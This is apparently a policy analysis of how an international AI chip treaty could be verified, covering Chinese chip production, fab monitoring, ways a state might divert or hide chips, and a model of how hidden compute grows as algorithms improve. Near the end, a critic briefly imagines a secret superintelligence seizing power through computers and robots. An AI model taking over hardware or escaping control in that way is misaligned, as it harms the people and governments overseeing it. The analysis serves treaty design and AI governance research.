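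Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 in an optimistic scenario where Chinese companies process 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. Epoch AI stresses that this is a rough calculation, and it depends on the performance of a chip that Huawei hasn't yet described. Huawei would still be far behind Nvidia, but in that one year it would add more than half as much computing power as the whole world had at the end of 2025.

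### Tools

The foreign machines are the hardest part to replace. Chinese companies still buy DUV machines from ASML, which got about 16% of its sales from China in the first half of 2026. In July, a source told Reuters that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had begun mass production of a Chinese version. The plan is to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*.

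These machines would matter most if Western governments blocked companies from selling or servicing the foreign ones. They need more testing and don't yet match ASML's. JP Morgan analysts warned that building a few is very different from building machines that print thousands of wafers accurately and reliably.

EUV is much further away. A secret project in Shenzhen finished a prototype in early 2025, with help from former ASML engineers and some components from older ASML machines. The prototype produces EUV light but had not made a working chip by December 2025. Jacobs reports in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* that the official target for a working chip is 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

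Making a working chip with EUV light would be only a first step for China. In October 2026, the Chinese company Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source with a claimed power of 15 watts. ASML's commercial machines use sources of 250 watts or more, and ASML and its supplier needed about six years to get from 11 watts to between 125 and 150. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* adds that China would still need suppliers for the mirrors and moving stages, among other things. Analysts in the Wall Street Journal report think China will need at least ten years, and perhaps as many as 50, to catch up with today's EUV technology. If it takes ten, a treaty meant to last for decades would still be in force when China caught up.

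Huawei is also looking for ways to do without EUV. It has filed patents on printing each layer in four passes, though Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) says it is unclear whether Huawei can reach the cutting edge. It also plans to stack two layers of processor circuits, which would roughly double the transistors in the same area. Export controls don't cover most of the equipment for bonding the layers. Huawei is starting with phone chips and doesn't plan a stacked Ascend until 2030.

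### What the sceptics got right

In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), McGuire argued that Huawei was falling further behind and that the United States should therefore keep its controls. Even on assumptions he called very aggressive, he expected Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's to fall from 5% in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

McGuire's aggressive case for 2025 was that Huawei would make 800,000 chips, double the highest public estimate at the time. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make about that many, which is more than McGuire thought likely. Huawei's share of computing power in 2026 is still close to what he predicted, because Nvidia's chips have improved so much.

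Epoch AI and McGuire both assess China's position in a race, and comparing Huawei's output with Nvidia's is the right way to do that. A limit on AI computing has to address the absolute amount, because a million H100-equivalents can train the same model whether Nvidia made 20 million that year or none. If a treaty stopped production everywhere outside China, Huawei would produce most of the world's new supply.

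### Do controls speed up the substitution?

Critics of export controls and built-in tracking argue that both push China to replace American chips sooner. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes this argument about the Chip Security Act. It compares the bill to the Clipper chip, a US plan in the 1990s for encryption hardware that the government could unlock. That plan let foreign competitors advertise their products as more trustworthy.

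Its main recent example is the dispute over Nvidia's H20. In July 2025, weeks after the US government lifted its restriction on the chip, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor security risks". The regulator cited claims by US experts that the chips could be located or disabled remotely. Nvidia denied that they had any backdoor.

Chinese officials were also pressing companies to buy Chinese chips. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned large AI companies that anyone who refused to use them was a traitor. Officials took offence when the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said China could have Nvidia's "fourth best" product. They privately told companies to stop buying from Nvidia, while publicly raising security concerns.

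Nvidia's sales to Chinese data centres then collapsed. Bernstein put its share of China's AI chip market at 66% in 2024. In 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had fallen to zero, and the company told investors that it was "effectively foreclosed" from the market. By the autumn it was shipping a few H200s, a more powerful chip, but they brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that the research firm TrendForce forecasts a smaller fall, with all foreign suppliers together going from 34% of China's AI server market in 2025 to 21% in 2026.

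The controls clearly helped Chinese suppliers find customers. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* describes SMIC as having a captive market, because Chinese designers of advanced AI chips can't use TSMC. In a June 2026 survey of 60 Chinese technology executives, companies planned to spend 46% of their AI chip budgets on domestic products within a year, up from 30%.

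China wanted its own chip industry before the United States imposed export controls. Its Made in China 2025 plan dates from 2015, four years before the United States restricted sales to Huawei and seven years before the broad controls on advanced chips. At the time, China bought about 85% of its chips from abroad. The plan set aside about $150 billion of state money for chips, according to Arab48's *الصين تسرّع بناء صناعة رقائق محلية فائقة تحت ضغط الحظر الأميركي* (2026). Several projects failed, corruption investigations followed, and a leading company, Tsinghua Unigroup, went bankrupt.

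That history suggests the controls affected how fast China developed its own chips more than whether it tried to. State money alone had disappointing results, and progress sped up once companies like Huawei and Tencent had to work with Chinese manufacturers. Yet the controls also cut off EUV machines and HBM, and lacking them is the main reason Huawei can't make more chips now. With production at its limit, extra demand mostly raises prices in the short run. Over ten years, the additional revenue and engineering experience may matter more.

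McGuire instead sees China's refusal of the H20 as a tactic to get better chips. The US approved the H200 soon afterwards, which fits his view. But China then delayed those purchases too, and told companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad, while US rules required them to use the H200s inside China. A government that only wanted better chips would probably have worked harder to resolve that conflict.

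Built-in tracking is harder to blame. The H20 dispute came three months after Washington had cut off the same chip, and that interruption alone gave China a good reason to want a supplier that Washington couldn't control. Nobody has shown that the H20 contained a tracking feature. But a mere proposal for one was enough to give Beijing a public argument against American chips, and a real one would presumably strengthen that argument.

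### Whose rules reach which chips?

On-chip rules set by the United States alone would apply to a shrinking share of the world's AI chips. Huawei's share of the AI chips that it and Nvidia make was about 15% in 2025 and will be about 20% in 2026. Its share of those chips' total computing power is only about 4% and may not grow before 2028. The change is much greater inside China, where American rules would now affect few of the new chips that companies buy.

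For now, other countries can't escape US rules by buying from Huawei instead, because the company can't meet demand in China and sells to only a limited number of customers abroad. If the plans for 2030 succeed, it may have chips to spare.

The concentration of China's chip industry would help a joint agreement. As long as SMIC is the only Chinese manufacturer of processors this advanced, Beijing could put the same security features into Huawei's chips and those of its main domestic rivals with a single order. This concentration may not last, because Huawei is building its own fabs.

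## Could chip factories be monitored, and could a secret one exist?

Monitoring fewer than 20 chip factories (fabs) is easier than searching a whole country for hidden chips. But a state could still obtain unregulated chips by diverting them from a declared fab, declaring them as another kind of chip, or making them in a secret fab.

### What the draft treaty requires

In Article VI of the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues propose that a technical body monitor every facility that makes AI chips or might be making them, and track each new chip until it is installed at a declared site. Monitoring would run from the fabrication of processors and HBM through testing, packaging and assembly. Any facility the body can't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

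The article is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. Members could normally sell each other AI chips, but selling the machines that make them would need the consensus of an Executive Council. The council's initial members are the United States and China, so either could block a sale. Scher and colleagues reason that a chip is useful for only a few years, whereas a factory can keep producing chips for many. They especially want to prevent a state from joining the treaty, building up a chip industry and then leaving.

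The council could also cap each year's production. This would help the inspectors, because a given number of stolen chips would be a larger share of the total. But a cap would leave machines idle, and someone would have to check that they stayed idle. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using satellite images and electricity readings to confirm that a fab has shut down. Those methods would be less useful for a fab running at half capacity.

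Exactly what counts as an AI chip and how inspectors would monitor production are two of the hardest questions, and the draft leaves both to an unwritten annex. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI processors, is another complication. It isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for chips.

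### Counting from wafer to server

Each wafer carries many copies of a circuit, and the manufacturer cuts it into separate pieces called dies. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes several checks adapted from nuclear inspections, including instruments on the chipmaking machines, monitoring of the fab's purchases and searches of what leaves the site. Inspectors could use them to keep an account of production:

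1. They count the blank wafers that arrive and compare them with the number that the lithography machines process.
2. They record how many dies on each wafer pass the fab's tests and how many fail.
3. At the packaging plant, they count the dies and HBM stacks going in and the finished chips coming out.
4. They record each chip's identity number and check it again when the chip reaches its declared site.

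At every stage, everything that goes in must come out as a product, remain in stock or be destroyed under supervision. Scher and Thiergart would add cameras and employee interviews, and they think inspections could begin within a year.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest the simpler check of estimating a fab's maximum output from its floor area or number of lithography machines. This gives only a loose limit, because a fab that claims to use 70% of its capacity could be using the other 30% for undeclared wafers. A tamper-resistant counter on each lithography machine would give a much tighter limit, since every layer of every wafer needs at least one exposure.

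Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a precedent. For 13 years, it let inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories and weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. But a wafer is only 30 centimetres across and less than a millimetre thick, so inspectors at a fab would have to search bags as well as lorries.

They would also need to see how many dies fail, which chip companies usually treat as a trade secret. Nuclear inspections give some reason to think owners could accept this. Baker notes that states have allowed inspectors and video cameras near sensitive centrifuge designs, and that the IAEA reported in 1998 that it knew of no substantiated leak of its inspection data since 1970.

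### What 1,000 wafers a month could produce

If a state diverted 1,000 wafers a month from a declared fab, the number of chips it got would depend on the size and yield of the dies. The table uses Epoch AI's die sizes for two Huawei chips and the yields calculated earlier from Epoch AI's assumptions, except that the middle row uses a higher yield for the larger die. Each chip contains two dies, and the calculation ignores packaging losses.

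| Design | Dies per wafer | Yield | Good dies per wafer | Chips per year | H100-equivalents per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, 665 mm² dies | 80 | 18% | 14 | 84,000 | 65,000 |
| The same dies with a better yield | 80 | 31% | 25 | 150,000 | 116,000 |
| Ascend 950, 400 mm² dies | 140 | 35% | 49 | 294,000 | 150,000 |

In the middle case, one year's chips could perform 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest cap in the treaty proposals, in a little over three months.

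Estimates of China's current capacity for advanced chips range from under 20,000 to about 60,000 wafers a month. If 1,000 wafers went missing each month, they would be about 5% of the lower figure and 1.7% of the higher one, but only 0.2% of output if China reaches its reported target of 500,000 a month by 2030. Even then, inspectors with proper access should notice the loss, because they can count individual wafers.

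Lying about the yield would be safer for the state. Suppose a fab processes 4,000 wafers of Ascend 950 dies a month, about what Huawei needs for its 2026 output, and reports a yield of 30% when the true yield is 35%. It could then secretly keep seven good dies from each wafer, enough for 168,000 chips a year, or 86,000 H100-equivalents. No wafers would be missing, and a five-point difference wouldn't look suspicious by itself, because yields vary between batches and improve with experience.

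Inspectors could catch this by retesting some of the dies that had supposedly failed. In this example, about 7% of them would work, so a random sample of 40 would have a 95% chance of including at least one working die. Cameras would have to follow the dies from the first test onward to ensure that the state didn't replace the good ones with waste.

Some failed dies are also still useful, because a chip can often run with its faulty sections switched off. Destroying every die that the fab didn't package would therefore be safest. The MIRI draft forbids salvaging parts of defective chips without permission, and the annex would need to extend this rule to loose dies. At a yield of 31%, a fab produces more than two rejects for every good die, so most of the dies inspectors had to track would be rejects.

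The lowest cap needs much stricter controls. A hundred H100-equivalents could exceed it in about four months, and a state could make that many from about ten wafers at 25 good dies each. A fab with a capacity of 60,000 wafers a month would process 720,000 a year, so inspectors couldn't rely on yield statistics to find ten of them. They would need to control every wafer physically.

### Memory as a second count

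A stolen die is of little use until somebody packages it with memory. If each chip needed eight HBM stacks, the 150,000 chips in the middle row would need 1.2 million stacks. The state would have to steal those too, probably from another company's factory and possibly in another country.

This check fails if the state already has a stockpile. China stockpiled 13 million HBM stacks, enough for about 1.6 million chips at eight stacks each. Chinese companies also stockpiled processors. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that Huawei stockpiled dies and that TSMC made more than three million advanced dies for Chinese AI projects, sometimes in breach of US rules.

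The first declaration under a treaty should include loose dies, unfinished wafers and memory stacks, as well as finished chips. Otherwise, a state could keep making chips from parts it already had, even after inspectors took control of every fab. Packaging plants need monitoring for the same reason.

### Chips declared as something else

Most advanced wafers become processors for phones, computers and other products. A fab might therefore report a batch of AI processors as phone processors, and its wafer count would still be correct.

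Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily distinguish finished AI chips from other chips by their large amounts of HBM and their specialised circuits for multiplying tables of numbers. Identifying AI chips inside the fab is harder because the dies don't have their memory yet. A definition of AI chips that depended on HBM might also miss a chip designed to use slower memory. Wasil and colleagues suggest examining samples midway through production. Inspectors could also check the masks, the patterned plates that a fab uses to print circuits, against a list of approved designs.

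A manufacturer can also try to relabel a production process. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, describe this happening at the Chinese memory maker CXMT. US controls in 2022 covered CXMT's most advanced process, which had features of about 18 nanometres. In 2023, the United States changed how it measured those features, and the same process no longer fell under the controls. CXMT also renamed the process from 17 or 18.5 nanometres to 19. A treaty annex that defined an AI chip by a single measurement would be vulnerable to similar changes in measurement or labelling.

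If monitoring proves unworkable, Scher and colleagues suggest banning all new AI chips. This would end disputes about yields, because any AI chip leaving a fab would be a violation. But fabs would still make other chips on similar equipment, so inspectors would need to check that these weren't AI chips.

### Two buildings, one factory

An inspector also has to know where a factory ends. Patel and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis found that two of SMIC's fabs were joined by a bridge with an automatic track for moving wafers. They were in practice one factory, but US export rules treated them as two. One building was on a US blacklist because it made advanced processors, while the other could import many American machines as long as SMIC said they were for older kinds of chip.

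Patel and colleagues also report that Pengjin, a company that wasn't blacklisted, was building a fab across the street from PXW, a blacklisted maker of advanced processors. Both belonged to a network that they say Huawei controlled. They add that a company could have a machine delivered to a warehouse and later move it into any fab.

This evidence dates from October 2024 and is partly circumstantial. Satellite photographs can show that two buildings are connected or close together, but not which wafers move between them. Because the companies had the means and a strong reason to share equipment, Patel and colleagues infer that they did.

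The bridge alone would make a treaty harder to verify. If inspectors monitored only the building that officially made AI chips, a wafer could enter next door, cross the bridge for the difficult steps and return for the rest. The count at the monitored building's front gate would miss it. Inspectors would need to treat connected buildings as one site and record where each machine was, as well as who had bought it.

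Patel and colleagues go further and recommend treating all fabs in China as interchangeable. That makes sense for export controls, because American officials can't follow a machine after its sale. But treaty inspectors could check each site, so they might be able to leave factories that really are older mostly alone.

### Could a state hide a whole fab?

Koopmanschap and Barten think secret fabs can't make frontier AI chips today, but they offer little evidence beyond the size and complexity of factories that make such chips. Their claim is more convincing for some states than for others.

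A secret fab could be small by industrial standards. A line processing 100 wafers a month would add no more than about half a percent to China's advanced capacity. At 25 good dies per wafer, it could still make 15,000 chips a year, or nearly 12,000 H100-equivalents. But it would need at least one of almost every type of machine, so it would be much more than a hundredth the size of a fab processing 10,000 wafers a month.

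Those machines also need spare parts and maintenance. Patel and colleagues estimated that if the United States blocked all chipmaking equipment with any American content, China's existing fabs would be badly handicapped or unable to operate within six months. A secret fab would need the same parts and maintenance but have no official customer to order them. But Patel and colleagues also estimated that Huawei's network alone would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, and a few machines might go missing from purchases on that scale. The US House Select Committee on the CCP found that gaps in the rules on servicing and checking machines after their sale had let Chinese fabs keep restricted equipment running.

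A fab also needs many engineers with practical knowledge that takes years to gain, as IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* explains. A secret fab would presumably recruit most of them from declared fabs, where colleagues might notice that they had left. Scher and Thiergart think a whistleblower programme might be enough to expose a secret supply chain.

China's EUV project is a useful test of this idea. The former ASML engineers on the team used false names, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025). The prototype fills almost a whole factory floor, according to OODA Loop's *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West*. The public heard about the prototype only in December 2025, months after the team had finished it, when people who knew about the project spoke to Reuters. Foreign intelligence agencies may have known earlier.

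That project had to hide only a single machine, whereas a secret fab would have to get hundreds of processing steps working reliably and find a source of HBM. CXMT is struggling to make good HBM even in the open, so a secret fab would probably depend on stolen or stockpiled memory.

Koopmanschap and Barten are therefore probably right about a state that would have to build an advanced chip industry in secret. A secret production line is more plausible in a country like China, which already has the engineers, the machines and a large legal chip industry that could hide the purchases. Even there, a secret line would be a difficult and risky way to get frontier chips as long as they could be diverted from a declared fab.

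### Why nuclear inspectors missed secret sites

Better monitoring of declared fabs would make a secret one more attractive, and something similar has happened with nuclear facilities. Baker found no state that had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's standard safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while those safeguards were in force, and the inspectors failed to notice.

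The original nuclear agreements focused on declared sites. According to the experts Baker cites, the negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find any secret ones, and thought building a complete nuclear fuel cycle alone would be too hard for most states. Much of today's confidence about secret fabs depends on the same two assumptions.

In the late 1990s, the IAEA began supplementing its safeguards agreements with new ones that gave inspectors more access to undeclared places. Baker knows of no state that has tried to build or run a secret fuel-cycle facility under one of the new agreements, although inspectors did find undeclared activity in Iran. Checking for undeclared activity can be slow. The agency's report on 2021 shows it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both kinds of agreement had any undeclared material or activities.

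From the start, a chip treaty could include the right to visit suspected fabs. Baker would combine these visits with satellite surveillance and checks on sales by equipment and material suppliers. The sales records would help most while a state still had to buy its machines abroad.

### When would a secret fab become easier?

Tracking foreign machines becomes less useful as China makes more of its own. If a Chinese toolmaker left one of its new DUV machines out of its declaration, inspectors would have no Dutch sales record to check against, so they would have to monitor the toolmaker as closely as the fab.

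Scher and colleagues suggest EUV machines as a key item to monitor, but SMIC makes Huawei's processors with DUV machines, so a register limited to EUV would miss the machines behind China's present output. The register would also need to cover second-hand equipment and parts, since the Chinese EUV prototype contains components from older ASML machines. Baker's scheme would have inspectors watch old chipmaking machines being destroyed, to prevent someone from reporting a machine as scrap and then using it elsewhere.

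An older manufacturing process would make a secret fab simpler still. Suppose the line with 100 wafers a month used an older process and made chips only a tenth as powerful as an H100. With the same number of good dies per wafer, it would produce 1,500 H100-equivalents a year. If all of them could work together, that one year's output would reach:

- 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight days;
- 10²⁵ FLOP in about 11 weeks;
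- 10²⁷ FLOP in about 21 years.

A fab like this would be almost useless for breaking the highest cap but very useful for breaking the lowest. Its chips would use more electricity for the same work, which would make the data centre easier to find, but 1,500 H100-equivalents could be spread over many small sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden data centres to become a problem before secret fabs do, because at any given threshold the fab is larger and easier to find. This is probably true when comparing one fab with one data centre, but a fab can supply new data centres every year. If inspectors find a hidden data centre and remove its chips, a secret fab can replace them. Searching for fabs could therefore be worth more effort than their number suggests, even if data centres are harder to find.

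### Hidden changes inside the chip

If a treaty relies on licence locks or meters inside the chips, inspectors must also check that the fab has built them correctly. A state that owns a fab might secretly weaken the locks in chips for its own use, and states that buy from a rival's fab might fear that the chips contain a hidden switch that could disable them.

Engineers call a hidden change of this kind a hardware Trojan. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, places the risk mainly in the early stages of design and manufacture. Scher and Thiergart propose that international inspectors evaluate each design and then compare a few randomly chosen chips with it. They think inspectors may have to repeat such tests at many points during development.

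The number of chips inspectors need to examine depends on how the state made the change. If it used altered masks for every wafer, all the chips have the same flaw, so one chip would be enough. If it used them for only 1% of the wafers, inspectors would need about 300 random chips for a 95% chance of including an altered one. Recognising the change is harder, since an H100 has about 80 billion transistors and a Trojan might involve very few of them. A thorough examination also destroys the chip, so inspectors can never examine the chips that go into use as thoroughly.

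The industry association SEMI describes a way to link the records of each manufacturing step cryptographically, so that altering one later would leave evidence. This could help show that the dies arriving at a packaging plant came from the wafers inspectors had seen. But an entry could still be false when it is made, and under a treaty the person making it might work for the cheating state. Inspectors would need their own cameras or instruments to check the records.

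In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026), Ilhan, Withers and colleagues at Oxford University's AI governance programme and elsewhere review the available defences against such attacks and conclude that no single technique gives enough protection. They recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the chips where a successful attack would do the most damage. Neutral organisations would carry out the verification, and companies would share data in ways that protected their secrets.

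The advice to concentrate on the most important chips is practical, because nobody could examine every component of a data centre in such detail. Finding a neutral organisation may be harder, since it would need experts on the most advanced fabs, and most of them work for companies or governments with an interest in the result.

A treaty could avoid much of this problem by putting its locks and meters in the separate devices that Baker and colleagues recommend, with circuits simple enough for both sides to examine. For the AI chips themselves, inspectors would then mainly have to make sure they had counted them all.

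## How much unregulated computing can a limit tolerate, and for how long?

No inspection system will account for every AI chip. Some owners will hide chips before a treaty begins, new ones may be diverted from fabs, and countries that don't join can keep making their own. Whether the missing chips matter depends on what their owners can do with them, which changes as the chips break and algorithms improve.

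### A model with four numbers

A simple model needs four quantities:

- H, the stock of unregulated chips, in H100-equivalents;
- f, the share of those chips that fail each year;
- P, the number of new unregulated chips added each year;
- g, the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. If g is 3, a developer needs a third as much computing each year to build an equally capable model.

Each year the stock goes from H to H × (1 − f) + P, and better algorithms multiply what each working chip can achieve by g. If P is zero, the stock's effective computing therefore changes each year by a factor of

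g × (1 − f)

With f at 10% and g at 3, the factor is 2.7. An owner who never obtained another chip could still do 2.7 times as much each year as the year before, or about 140 times as much after five years and 20,000 times after ten. The stock becomes less dangerous only if g falls below about 1.11 (1 ÷ 0.9).

Scher and colleagues convert H to FLOP by assuming that each H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A hidden project might achieve only 40% of that rate. Sixteen H100s would then need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP instead of two, and 100,000 would need about seven hours instead of just under three. The choice of rate matters less than these times suggest, because a stock growing 2.7-fold a year makes up the difference in 11 months. The calculations below use the slower rate.

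The model assumes that the hidden project learns of every new algorithm and can use all its chips together. Both assumptions favour the cheater.

### How fast do computing needs fall?

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that puts g between 2 and 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates g by comparing models' test scores with their release dates and the computing used to train them. Its central estimate is 6, but the result ranges from 1 to 50 depending on the assumptions. For the models with the most efficient algorithms, the central estimate is 9, with a range of 3 to 40. Scher and colleagues use a threefold gain, which is towards the low end of current estimates. A hidden stock would become less dangerous only if g were at the very bottom of the widest range.

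A yearly average may also be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to one change, the switch from an older kind of language model, the LSTM, to the transformer. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If future progress is as uneven, g could stay near 1 for years until one discovery suddenly made every hidden chip many times more useful.

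The same paper finds much smaller gains in small training runs. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain over a decade, or about 2.7-fold a year. For runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over that decade may have been only 20-fold, or 1.35-fold a year. At that rate, a hidden stock that lost 10% of its chips a year would become 21% more capable each year.

This is weak reassurance, because one H100 performs 10¹⁶ FLOP in 25 seconds. Sixteen of them running for a year would perform 2 × 10²³ FLOP, 20 million times as much. Still, a hidden project might benefit less from new algorithms than the big companies that developed them.

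### How fast do chips fail?

The 10% figure for f is a guess. A reader of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 proposal from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, suggested that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If 80% failed in five years at a steady rate, f would be 28%.

Meta's 54-day record of interruptions while training Llama 3.1 suggests a lower number. If every interruption had permanently destroyed one chip, f would have been 17%. The true rate was presumably lower, because software and network faults also interrupt training and technicians can fix some broken hardware. However, the record covers only 54 days, so it can't show how often chips fail after five years.

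Better data would change the answer only slightly when algorithms are improving quickly. With g at 3, more than two-thirds of the chips would have to fail every year to stop the hidden stock from becoming more capable.

An owner could also switch the chips off and wait for other people's research. If g is 3, a year's work on those chips after a five-year wait would achieve as much as 243 years' work on them today. Stored chips would also be harder to find.

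### How many hidden chips are too many?

The answer depends on how much computing a dangerous model needs, which nobody knows. Suppose training one would take 10²⁷ FLOP today, the highest cap in the treaty proposals, and that a state is willing to spend a year on it. The table shows how many H100-equivalents the state would have to hide at the start to succeed after a given wait, if 10% of the chips fail each year and no new ones arrive.

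| Wait | g = 1.2 | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79,000 | 79,000 | 79,000 | 79,000 |
| 5 years | 54,000 | 4,200 | 550 | 17 |
| 10 years | 37,000 | 220 | 4 | Less than 1 |

If the dangerous model needed 10²⁹ FLOP today, every number would be 100 times larger. With g at 3, the limit could then tolerate about 55,000 hidden chips for five years, but only about 400 for ten. Scher guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, which is too many for a ten-year halt in either case.

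Searching harder for hidden chips helps less than one might expect. With g at 3, finding half of them delays the state by about eight months, and cutting the hidden stock from 500,000 chips to 10,000 delays it by about four years. If g were 1.2, the same cut would delay it by about 50 years. Inspections therefore delay the state far longer if something also slows algorithmic improvement.

A steady supply of new chips keeps the stock from wearing out. Whatever its initial size, the stock approaches annual production divided by the annual failure rate (P ÷ f). If 10% of chips failed each year, a secret production line making 12,000 H100-equivalents a year would eventually sustain a stock of 120,000. At the same failure rate, if China stayed outside the agreement and kept producing at its estimated 2026 rate of about 1.1 million a year, it would eventually sustain a stock of 11 million.

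The parties could lower their cap as algorithms improved, but only for a limited time. If g is 3, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP after ten years to give the same protection, and a single H100 could perform that much computation in 12 hours.

The permitted exceptions would also become dangerous, even if nobody hid anything. The MIRI draft lets people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, a cluster that would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. After ten years with g at 3, a year of computing on such a cluster could match what now takes 10²⁸ FLOP.

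### Slowing the research

Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as chips. Their draft covers work that makes AI more capable or efficient, and work that would undermine verification. MIRI acknowledges that it doesn't yet have a precise definition of this research or a settled way to verify the ban.

Limits on chips alone would do little to slow research. MIRI cites an early study in which about two-thirds of recent innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s supply. About two-thirds also used less than 10²² FLOP for their experiments, the level at which monitoring of training begins under the draft. MIRI concludes that its chip controls would have blocked only about a third of the innovations.

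The study may overstate how much a small team could achieve, since many ideas that work in small models need testing in large ones. MIRI proposes a list of approved techniques to make that testing harder. Anyone training a model with more than 10²² FLOP would have to give the code to inspectors, who would check it for methods that weren't on the list. This could stop a secret team from testing its ideas on monitored chips, but not on chips it had hidden.

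Inspectors could also watch the researchers. MIRI counts roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies and thinks only a few hundred people may be critical to progress. Scher guesses that if the 500 most important researchers stopped working, algorithms would improve at about a third of their current rate.

In the model, slowing progress to a third of its current rate would reduce g from 3 to the cube root of 3, or 1.44. A hidden stock losing 10% of its chips annually would then become 30% more capable each year instead of 170%, and its capability would take more than two and a half years to double instead of about eight months. Stopping the growth entirely would require slowing progress to about a tenth of its current rate.

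MIRI suggests placing auditors permanently inside companies that used to do AI research. Each US nuclear power plant already has two resident government inspectors. Auditors could confirm that a company such as OpenAI had moved from research to selling products based on existing models, but they would be much less likely to find a government team working elsewhere.

The plan to watch a few hundred people also depends on people doing the research. In November 2025, MIRI thought they still were, but warned that AI systems might soon take over much of the work and gave this as a main reason to reach an agreement early. Once AI systems do much of the research, a state could use hidden chips to run those systems as well as its experiments.

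### Plan A

*Plan A*, a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project, would let AI development continue under joint supervision. It describes what the project thinks governments should do. It isn't a prediction, as Rodriguez and Cox (2026) note in their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project.

In the scenario, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, find existing chips and move them to data centres that both countries can inspect. They then allow AI to advance at an agreed pace until the mid-2030s, when they pause its development at roughly the level of the best human experts. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of around 2030.

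In the scenario described in Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments track 98.5% of existing chips. Alexander, a blogger, wrote some of the scenario but is not listed as a co-author. He applies the percentage both to the world's chips and to China's alone, which gives very different numbers of untracked chips. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so if the percentage applies worldwide, 3 million would be untracked.

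The scenario's branch about a secret Chinese project assumes about 500,000 chips, or 0.25% of the world's stock. The scenario project's own estimate for a well-run Chinese effort to divert chips is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing. Tracking 98.5% would leave 1.5% hidden, which is close to the top of that range. This would still be far more hidden computing than Scher expects, because Plan A begins after several more years of chip production.

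Alexander reports that the hidden chips would need more than a decade to produce an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. One reader was baffled that a secret project would need so long, since the pause begins only about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived.

The secret project would have very little computing. Before the deal, about half of the 200 million chips were already working on AI research and development, 200 times as many as the secret project has. In the simple model, if g is 3 and 10% of its chips fail each year, the secret project would need a little over five years to match what those 100 million chips could do at the start. It would need more than ten years only if g were below about 1.9.

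The AI Futures Project's model is much more detailed, but it also depends on algorithms improving more slowly than they do now. In a discussion of a complete shutdown, one author imagined a secret project making its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient during the 2030s, or 1.3 to 1.6 times more efficient each year. That rate is plausible for an isolated team with few chips, but low for a team that can read everyone else's research.

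The authors estimate a roughly 10% chance that such a project secretly builds AI at the level of top human experts before 2040. They are more worried that the deal will collapse or seriously weaken by then, which they consider about 50% likely.

### Can a monitored project stay ahead?

Plan A can tolerate hidden chips becoming more capable, because its supervised projects are also advancing. If supervised and secret projects use the same algorithms, g multiplies the capability of both without changing the ratio between them. A supervised programme with 100 million chips starts with 200 times as much computing as a secret one with 500,000. If the supervised programme replaces its broken chips and the secret one can't, it will have more than 570 times as much after ten years.

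This is why Plan A aims for progress to come mainly from adding chips. Inspectors can count chips and keep them away from a secret project, but they can't take back an algorithm once people know it. Plan A would require companies to publish their research but keep their finished models private. It predicts that companies will invest less in finding better algorithms if competitors can immediately copy them.

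A large lead is useful if the main danger is that a rival will gain a military or economic advantage. One author argues that 100,000 hidden chips would give a state little advantage under Plan A but might give it a large one under a complete shutdown, when nobody else would be advancing. A critic replied that a secret superintelligence would find it easier to seize power under Plan A, because it would have far more computers and robots to take over.

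The lead is much less useful if the danger is an AI that nobody can control. A state that is ten years behind could still build one eventually, and the supervised project might build one first. MIRI makes a similar point about international oversight in general, arguing that there would be little need for a halt if governments could safely supervise the development of superintelligence.

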